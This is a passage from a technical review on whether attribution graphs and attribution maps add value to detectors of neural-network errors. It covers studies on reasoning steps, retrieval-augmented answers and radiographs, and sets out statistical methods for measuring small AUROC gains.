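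Length is a strong baseline in related work. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) tested probes on reasoning models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. No single probe was more accurate than a rule based only on the length of the reasoning at locating the step where the reasoning failed.

Another result suggests that part of CRV's signal reflects how difficult the step is. When the researchers built the graph at the end of the previous step, before the model had written the step being checked, the AUROC was still 86 on arithmetic and 70 on GSM8K. On GSM8K, this was as good as building the graph after the step. Because the step hadn't been written yet, the detector couldn't have been finding a faulty calculation in it. It may have been detecting a plan that would go wrong, or simply that a difficult step came next.

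The study compares graph features with activation probes and finds this set of graph features far more useful than the hidden states the probes received. But it never adds the graph features to a probe, so it doesn't measure how much attribution helps when the activations and confidence features are held equal.

### Transfer between tasks

Each row of the next table is a version of CRV trained on different steps, and each column is a test task. The values are again AUROC × 100.

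| Training data | Boolean | Arithmetic | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boolean | 75.87 | 69.59 | 44.37 |
| Arithmetic | 61.58 | 92.47 | 57.04 |
| GSM8K | 45.77 | 55.11 | 70.17 |
| All three | 65.18 | 90.51 | 70.62 |
| Best baseline | 58.81 | 76.45 | 62.55 |

CRV transferred poorly to tasks it wasn't trained on. It beat the best baseline in only one of six transfers, the one from arithmetic to Boolean expressions, and its score fell below 50 in two. The feature patterns that indicate errors on word problems may therefore indicate correct steps on Boolean expressions, much as the weight for anatomical enrichment changed sign between hospitals. Training on all three tasks mostly solved the problem for arithmetic and GSM8K, but an operator can't train CRV on a task that has no labelled errors.

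Zhao and colleagues interpret the poor transfer as evidence that models fail in different ways on different tasks. The poor transfer could also mean that CRV learned the length and layout of typical solutions to each task, which would not transfer either.

### Changing a single feature

The features CRV uses could help detect errors without contributing to them, so Zhao and colleagues changed individual features while the model was generating text.

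In one case, the model had to evaluate 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7). It correctly computed 5 + 9 = 14, but then multiplied 7 by 14 instead of adding the second 7 first. CRV flagged this step. The features that mattered most in its decision led the researchers to an unusually active last-layer transcoder feature associated with multiplication. When they set this feature to zero and let the model continue from the same point, the model computed 14 + 7 = 21 and reached the correct answer, 147.

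The other case needed the opposite change. For −(5 + (4 × 9)), the model correctly reached 41 but then subtracted it from −1, which gave −42. After the researchers increased the activation of a multiplication feature, the model multiplied 41 by −1 instead and answered −41.

These examples show that the features affect what the model writes, which gives the method an advantage for repairing models. They are weaker evidence that it can detect errors. A last-layer feature for multiplication acts almost directly on the output, so switching it off should make multiplication less likely whether or not multiplying is a mistake. Zhao and colleagues present the two cases as a proof of concept and report no success rate over a larger set of errors. An activation-based detector could also find an unusually high activation without using a graph.

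The computation CRV requires limits its practical use. Training the transcoders took 32 high-end graphics processors, and the method has to build a graph for every step. Zhao and colleagues describe it as a tool for scientific analysis rather than a verifier for everyday use, and say it takes orders of magnitude more computation than the baselines. They tested only one model, and note that the patterns might not carry over to larger models or other designs. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) builds on CRV's premise, but uses graph structure to predict which layers of a network will support an accurate probe, rather than whether a particular answer is wrong. It finds that graph structure predicts this well beyond what a layer's depth alone predicts.

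### Answers based on retrieved documents

Retrieval-augmented generation gives a language model a question along with passages found by a search. The model can still answer wrongly even when the passages contain the right evidence. *Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails* (Guo, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses attribution graphs to study these failures in Llama 3 8B Instruct, on three question sets that require combining several passages.

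The researchers group the transcoder features by token, so that each edge in the graph measures how much one token's internal state contributed to another's. Graphs of correct answers had more steps in their longest paths and more densely connected nodes, while graphs of wrong answers had influence more concentrated on a single hub. They think the model often fails because it matches words in the question with words in the passages before it has adequately processed the question.

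Two groups' values can differ on average but overlap too heavily for useful detection. *Transcoders Trace Visual Grounding and Hallucinations in Vision-Language Models* (2026) also compares average graph properties, for 50 correct and 100 hallucinated answers about images. Guo and colleagues went further and trained a detector, a small neural network that receives the whole graph, including the strength of each edge, and six summary statistics. For each collection, they used 500 labelled answers for training and validation and another 500 for testing, with half of each 500 correct.

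The paper compares the graph detector with one baseline, which asks the language model whether the answer it just gave is correct and takes whichever of "Yes" and "No" has the higher probability. The graph detector improved average accuracy by 11.53% over this baseline. This may be a relative improvement, because the paper elsewhere describes an increase from 56.5% to 61.6% as 9%.

The baseline is easy to beat. The graph detector learned from hundreds of labelled answers, while the baseline used no labels and a fixed threshold. If the model answered "Yes" nearly every time, the baseline's accuracy would be close to 50%, even if the probability of "Yes" ranked right answers above wrong ones. Using the labelled answers to choose the threshold would have been a simple improvement. The study also didn't train a probe on the model's activations, so it shows that attribution graphs contain information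 about errors, but not that they add any beyond what the activations contain.

The increase in accuracy from 56.5% to 61.6% comes from a separate experiment that changed the model's behaviour. Guo and colleagues constructed 667 questions whose passages mixed relevant evidence with distractions. In the early layers, they strengthened attention among the question's tokens and weakened attention to the retrieved passages. In later layers, they strengthened the connection between the question and the answer being written. The model then answered about 34 more questions correctly. This supports their explanation of why the model fails, but they adjusted the model for every question, without using the error detector.

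## What would show that adding attribution genuinely helps?

None of the studies described so far reports how much attribution improves an error detector that already uses both confidence and activations. Measuring this requires training only one more detector. But the improvement is likely to be small, and a small improvement can have many causes besides attribution. Each requirement below rules out one of these other causes.

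### Four detectors on one classifier

The researcher keeps one trained base classifier fixed, so that every detector has to predict the same errors. The researcher then divides labelled images that were not used to build the classifier into three groups: a calibration set for fitting the detectors, a validation set for choosing their settings, and a test set used only for the final evaluation. All images from one patient belong in the same group, because a detector could otherwise score well by recognising patients.

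The researcher then fits four detectors. The values in this table are invented.

| Features | Failure AUROC |
|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.880 |
| Confidence and activations | 0.895 |
| Confidence and attributions | 0.893 |
| Confidence, activations and attributions | 0.896 |

Here, adding attributions to a detector that uses only confidence raises the failure AUROC by 0.013, but adding them to one that also uses activations raises it by 0.001. A study that left out activations would report the gain of 0.013. That gain would be real, but adding activations to confidence gives a slightly larger one, and the network has already computed them. The relevant gain is therefore 0.001, which conditional probing measures when the baseline includes both confidence and activations.

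The detector with only confidence and attributions is still worth fitting. If a handful of attribution features does almost as well as 768 activations, an operator with few labelled errors might prefer the smaller set. Attributions might also help a detector that has activations, even if they add nothing to confidence alone. That gain could depend on particular combinations of activations and attributions. A logistic model can't use these combinations unless its inputs include products of the features, so the comparison should also use a more flexible model, such as boosted trees.

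### A strong baseline

The confidence features should include the maximum softmax probability at 64-bit precision, the decision margin and the predicted class. The predicted class matters because an attribution feature may do little more than reveal it. In the radiograph study, enrichment predicted errors better at one hospital than at another, largely because the mix of predicted findings differed between them. Chapagai and colleagues did not give their detectors the finding as an input, so the gains of up to 0.052 for missed findings, which appeared after refitting at each site, could partly come from attribution features that reveal the finding. Adding one yes-or-no input per finding would test this.

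The baseline also needs interactions between the activations and the predicted class, because last-layer attributions give a linear probe these interactions. With 10 classes and 768 activations, using separate weights for each class means fitting 7,680 weights, which a strong penalty can keep from overfitting. With 1,000 classes, a small neural network that takes the activations and class probabilities as input is more practical.

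If attribution helps only when the calibration set is small, it probably helps because it is easier to learn from. The researcher can check this by refitting all four detectors with, say, 100, 500 and 2,000 errors. A gain that persists as the number of errors grows suggests that attributions contain information the baseline features lack, such as the location of the evidence.

Each detector should get the same number of tuning attempts on the same validation images, and the layer, pooling method and penalty all count as settings to tune. Every detector should also have access to the same extra tools. Enrichment relies on a program that outlines the chest, so the activation baseline should include the share of activation inside that outline. Otherwise, a gain from the outline could be mistaken for a gain from attribution.

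### Three controls

Each control replaces the real attributions with substitutes and refits the combined detector.

| Substitute | What it keeps | What a gain would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Attributions from another input with the same predicted class | The number of features and their typical values for that class | The gain doesn't depend on the attributions of the particular input |
| Attributions from a copy of the network with randomised weights | The input, the network's design and the attribution method | The gain doesn't depend on what the network learned |
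| Random numbers | The number of features | The experiment has a flaw, or the gain is due to chance |

Shuffling attributions between inputs also breaks their link with the activations, so the shuffled features differ from the real ones in more than one way. *Comparing ROC Curves Derived From Regression Models* (Seshan, Gonen and Begg, 2011) preserves that link by predicting the new feature from the baseline features with linear regression, shuffling only the remainders, and adding them back to the predictions. Suppose an image's attribution is 5 and the baseline features predict 4, so the remainder is 1. If the shuffle replaces that remainder with −2 from another image, the new value is 2. The shuffled feature keeps everything that the baseline features predict linearly, so any real gain over it must come from the remainder.

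The control with randomised weights is stricter than the usual check on attribution maps. Chapagai and colleagues showed that their maps changed when they randomised the last layers, but they did not refit the error detector on the randomised maps. Maps from a network with random weights could still help predict errors. For example, a blurred photograph may produce a smoother map than a sharp one in any network, and the base classifier is more likely to get blurred photographs wrong. This control should still use the class that the real network predicted as the attribution target.

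Adding random numbers to the detector's inputs should leave the failure AUROC unchanged or lower it, because the detector has to fit more weights without gaining any information. If adding 768 attributions leaves the AUROC unchanged but adding 768 random numbers lowers it by 0.02, the attributions probably do contain information about errors, but not enough to outweigh the harm from fitting so many extra weights. Using fewer attributions might then raise the AUROC. If random numbers appear to help by more than chance would explain, the researcher may have chosen settings on the test set.

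### Adding a method to an existing toolbox

Research on sparse autoencoders addresses a similar question. A sparse autoencoder converts a layer's activations into a much longer list of features, nearly all zero, from which it can approximately reconstruct the activations. Like a layer's attributions, these features are a fixed function of its activations, so they can help a probe only by making information already in the activations easier to use.

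Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested the question in their title, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as telling whether a newspaper headline appeared on the front page. They trained probes on the activations of the language model Gemma 2 9B. The baseline consisted of five methods: logistic regression, logistic regression on compressed activations, nearest neighbours, boosted trees and a small neural network. They tried ten settings for each method.

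For each task, the researchers chose whichever of five methods had the best AUROC on validation data and recorded its AUROC on test data. They then added probes on autoencoder features as a sixth method and repeated the procedure. The difference in test AUROC measures how much the new method adds to the other five. Choosing on validation data is essential because a new method that is no better than the others will still have the best test AUROC on some tasks by luck.

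With plenty of balanced training data, the procedure chose an autoencoder probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average test AUROC fell slightly. The average also did not improve with few training examples or unbalanced classes, the harder conditions in which the researchers expected the new features to be more useful.

They also trained probes on ordinary data and tested them on altered data, such as translated text. They couldn't use validation data to choose a method here, so they compared one autoencoder probe directly with logistic regression. Logistic regression generalised better. One autoencoder feature detected the phrase "living room" with an AUROC of 0.99 in English and 0.64 after translation into French.

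In a test on 60 tasks, the results depended heavily on the strength of the baseline. Autoencoder probes that read every token beat baselines that read only the last token on 19.6% of tasks. When Kantamneni and colleagues added a baseline that also read every token, and let both sides choose between reading every token and reading only the last, the autoencoder probes won on only 8.7% of tasks. The comparison between CRV and single-layer activation probes has the same problem, because those probes read only one layer.

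These probes predicted properties of a text rather than a model's mistakes, so the result is not direct evidence about error detection. The procedure also chooses between methods instead of combining their features, so the new methods in a toolbox test of attribution should include detectors that combine them.

### How precisely a test set can measure a gain

Suppose a classifier is 95% accurate on 10,000 test images, which leaves 500 errors. The Hanley-McNeil formula approximates the standard error of a failure AUROC of $A$ with $n_e$ errors and $n_c$ correct answers:

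$$\text{SE}^2 = \frac{A(1-A) + (n_e-1)(Q_1-A^2) + (n_c-1)(Q_2-A^2)}{n_e\,n_c}$$

$$Q_1 = \frac{A}{2-A}, \qquad Q_2 = \frac{2A^2}{1+A}$$

For $A = 0.90$, the standard error is about 0.009, so a 95% interval is about ±0.018. Nearly all this uncertainty comes from the small number of errors, and ten times as many correct answers would barely reduce it.

Two detectors tested on the same images usually do well or badly together, so their difference is more certain than either value. If the two AUROC estimates have a correlation of $r$, the standard error of their difference is

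$$\text{SE}_{\text{diff}} = \text{SE}\,\sqrt{2(1-r)}$$

With $r = 0.9$, the standard error is about 0.004, and the 95% interval is about ±0.008. A measured gain of 0.005 would then have an interval from −0.003 to 0.013, so the researcher couldn't tell it from no gain. An 80% chance of detecting a true gain of 0.005 would require about 2,700 errors, or 54,000 images at the same accuracy.

These figures are approximate because the formula assumes a particular shape for the score distributions. With equal bell-shaped distributions, the interval would be about ±0.006. The correlation matters more, since $r = 0.98$ would shrink the original interval from ±0.008 to less than ±0.004. Chapagai and colleagues' intervals imply a correlation of about that size, which is high because their two detectors for DenseNet-121 differed by only one feature with a small weight. Their interval for the change was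 about ±0.003 on 9,296 NIH flags, 5,908 of them wrong, and about ±0.012 on CheXpert's 480 flags. A detector with hundreds of added attributions would probably correlate less closely with its baseline.

A paired bootstrap estimates the interval without assuming a shape or a correlation:

1. Draw 10,000 images from the test set at random, putting each one back after drawing it, so that some appear several times and others not at all.
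2. Compute the failure AUROC of both detectors on this sample and subtract one from the other.
3. Repeat this 1,000 times or more and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the differences.

Using the same sample for both detectors makes the bootstrap paired. If a sample contains many difficult images, both AUROC values fall, and much of the effect cancels out in the difference between them.

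The bootstrap should draw whole patients when patients have several images. The NIH test set contains 21,834 radiographs from 6,161 patients, with 12 decisions per radiograph, or about 43 per patient. Treating these decisions as independent would make the interval too narrow. If each patient provided four equally informative results with a correlation of 0.5, the variance would be 1 + 3 × 0.5 = 2.5 times that of independent results, and the correct interval would be about 1.6 times as wide. Chapagai and colleagues drew whole patients except for VinDr-CXR, which provides no patient identifiers.

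All corrupted versions of one photograph should also stay together, and so should all reasoning steps from one maths problem. In a wildlife dataset, the natural grouping may be by camera, since images from one camera share a background.

### Why the standard test misbehaves

Researchers often compare two AUROC values with the DeLong test, which divides their difference by its standard error, estimated from the paired scores, and compares the result with a standard normal distribution. The test can give badly wrong results for nested models, where one model has all the inputs of the other and some extra ones, as with a detector that uses attributions and the same detector without them.

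*Misuse of DeLong test to compare AUCs for nested models* (Demler, Pencina and D'Agostino, 2012) examines the common case in which researchers fit and test both models on the same data. It shows that if the added feature is useless, the difference in AUROC doesn't follow the normal distribution that the DeLong test assumes. This makes the test too conservative, so it misses small and moderate gains.

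Seshan and colleagues trace this to two causes. Fitting gives a useless feature's weight whichever sign matches the data, so the feature usually raises the AUROC on that data, while the test assumes that it would lower the AUROC half the time. The fitted scores also depend on one another because their weights are estimated from the same examples. In one simulation with 500 examples and a useless feature, the test statistic had a mean of 0.35 and a variance of 0.23, instead of 0 and 1. The test typically gave a false positive once in 5,000 simulations, instead of the expected 250 times. When the feature was useful, the DeLong test detected it in 39% of simulations, and the Wald test, which checks whether the feature's fitted weight differs from zero, detected it in 91%.

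A separate test set removes much of the problem. Chen, Samuelson and colleagues (2013) argue in *On the assessment of the added value of new predictive biomarkers* that the DeLong test was designed for two fixed models and independent test data. When they simulated that case, the test's false-positive rate was between 4.4% and 5.4%, close to the intended 5%.

Seshan and colleagues consider the DeLong test invalid even on separate data, because it tests the wrong hypothesis. A useless feature almost never gets a weight of exactly zero, so it adds a little noise to the scores and slightly lowers the true AUROC. The two models' AUROCs can therefore differ even when the new feature contains no information. Chen and colleagues agree that equal AUROCs and an uninformative feature are different hypotheses, but they consider the first one useful to test. An operator choosing between two finished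 detectors needs to know which performs better, and can find out with the DeLong test or a paired bootstrap on new data. Neither method can show whether attributions would help if someone refitted the detectors on another calibration set.

To find out whether the feature contains information, Demler and colleagues recommend testing only its association with the outcome and, if that is significant, estimating the change in AUROC with a confidence interval. Vickers, Cronin and Begg (2011), in *One statistical test is sufficient for assessing new predictive markers*, also advise against requiring both an association test and an AUROC test to be significant, because this makes real improvements harder to detect.

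Association tests can also give too many false positives when errors are few. Chen and colleagues simulated adding one useless feature to a model with 15 others, using 30 positive and 60 negative cases. The likelihood-ratio test, which checks whether the larger model fits the data better than chance would explain, gave false positives 10% of the time, and the Wald test 8%. An error detector with hundreds of attributions and a few dozen errors would be far outside the range where these tests are reliable. Refitting the detector on many different shuffles of the attributions is better. If the real attributions improve test-set performance more than at least 95% of the shuffles do, the gain is unlikely to be due to chance.

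### Cross-validation, repeated runs and many attempts

Researchers with few labelled errors often use cross-validation to test on every example. Significance tests can then give too many false positives, because the training sets overlap and the results from different folds are not independent. *Widespread use of invalid statistical tests in biomedical machine learning* (Zeng, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared pairs of models with equal expected performance. On one dataset, the DeLong test found a significant difference 21% of the time with ten-fold cross-validation, and 77% of the time when the cross-validation was repeated 30 times.

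Repeating cross-validation makes the problem worse. Two models almost always differ slightly on any particular dataset, so if a test counts every repetition as new evidence, even a tiny difference eventually becomes significant. Zeng and colleagues reviewed 210 studies from leading biomedical journals and found that 204 ignored the dependence between folds. They propose a modified cross-validation that uses separate halves of the data to estimate this dependence. A single untouched test set is simpler when there are enough errors.

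Repeated training runs are still necessary, because a gain might depend on the random starting weights of one base classifier or on one choice of calibration images. A reasonable plan would be to train the classifier five times and, for each trained classifier, fit all four detectors on five different calibration samples. The 25 gains would show how much the result varies, but they wouldn't be independent, because every run uses the same test images.

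Trying many versions of attribution also produces false gains. Twelve layers, four attribution methods and three summaries make 144 combinations. Even if all of them were useless, about seven would differ significantly from the baseline at the 5% level. If the standard error of each difference were 0.004 and the results were independent, the best combination would show a gain of roughly 0.01 by luck.

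The simplest protection against false positives is to choose one combination on the validation set and test only that one. A researcher who wants to test all 144 can use the Holm correction, which compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/144, the next smallest with 0.05/143 and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold.

### The smallest gain worth having

With enough data, even a trivial gain becomes statistically significant, so the researcher should decide in advance how large a gain would justify the extra complexity. At 95% accuracy, Traub and colleagues' AUGRC formula implies that a gain of 0.005 in failure AUROC prevents about 24 silent failures per 100,000 inputs, averaged over acceptance levels. That might be worthwhile for a cancer screening programme but not for a photo album.

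Suppose the researcher sets the minimum improvement at 0.01. An interval from 0.012 to 0.020 shows that attribution helps enough, and one from −0.003 to 0.006 shows that it doesn't help enough. An interval from 0.002 to 0.014 shows that attribution helps, but not whether it helps enough.

A null result can therefore be informative if the interval is narrow. *Limited Incremental Value of Six Haemogram-Derived Inflammatory Indices for Detecting Endometrial Carcinoma*, a study of blood-count measures, follows Demler and colleagues' advice. None of the measures was significantly associated with the outcome once the other predictors were in the model, so the study uses its intervals to put an upper limit on any gain it could have missed. According to the study, these intervals are approximate when the true gain is close to zero.

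### New data and equal computing cost

The detectors also need testing under distribution shift without refitting. Everything fitted or chosen on the original data should stay fixed, including the weights, feature scaling and choice of layer. An operator at a new hospital may have no labelled errors to refit a detector with, and the changing sign of the enrichment weight shows how badly an old relationship can transfer. Researchers should report results from refitting on local labels separately, because those results don't measure how well the original detector transfers.

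Jaeger and colleagues add that such tests should label whether the classifier actually failed, not whether an image is unusual, and should cover several kinds of shift. Two outside hospitals, for example, provide only two examples of shift, however many patients each one has.

Finally, attribution should be compared with other uses of the same computing time. A backward pass takes roughly twice as long as a forward pass, so integrated gradients with 50 points takes about as long as 150 forward passes. The operator could instead run the classifier on 150 slightly altered copies of the image, a method called test-time augmentation, and measure how often the answer changes. The operator could also use an ensemble of separately trained networks. To keep the error labels the same, the ensemble should only score the base classifier's answer, for example by averaging the probabilities its members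 give to the chosen class.

Some attributions need almost no extra computation. For DenseNet-121, Chapagai and colleagues could calculate the maps for all 14 findings from a single forward pass, although they needed another network to outline the chest. LIME, by contrast, needed 1,000 altered copies of the radiograph for every explanation. Any gain from LIME would therefore have to exceed the gain from test-time augmentation with 1,000 copies.

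### How the published studies compare

Chapagai and colleagues come closest to this protocol. They specified their hypotheses in advance, used a paired bootstrap, tested at outside hospitals without refitting, and included a simple form of test-time augmentation in the baseline. But their baseline included neither activations nor the predicted finding, and they did not refit the detector with shuffled, randomised or random features. They also trained each base classifier only once.

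The table compares the main studies on the most basic requirements.

| Study | Predicts the classifier's own errors | Compares attribution with confidence | Compares attribution with activations | Measures the gain from adding attribution alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chapagai and colleagues (radiographs) | Yes | Yes | No | Yes, but only over confidence features |
| Chandrasekaran and colleagues (questions about photographs) | Yes | Yes | Partly: image features only | No |
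| Johnston and colleagues (Alice and Bob) | No | No | Yes | Partly: reports no improvement, without figures |
| Snyder and colleagues (factual answers) | Yes | Yes | Yes | No: adds several kinds of feature at once |
| Zhao and colleagues (reasoning steps) | Yes | Yes | Yes | No: removes groups of features that mix attribution with other signals |
| Guo and colleagues (answers from retrieved documents) | Yes | No | No | No |
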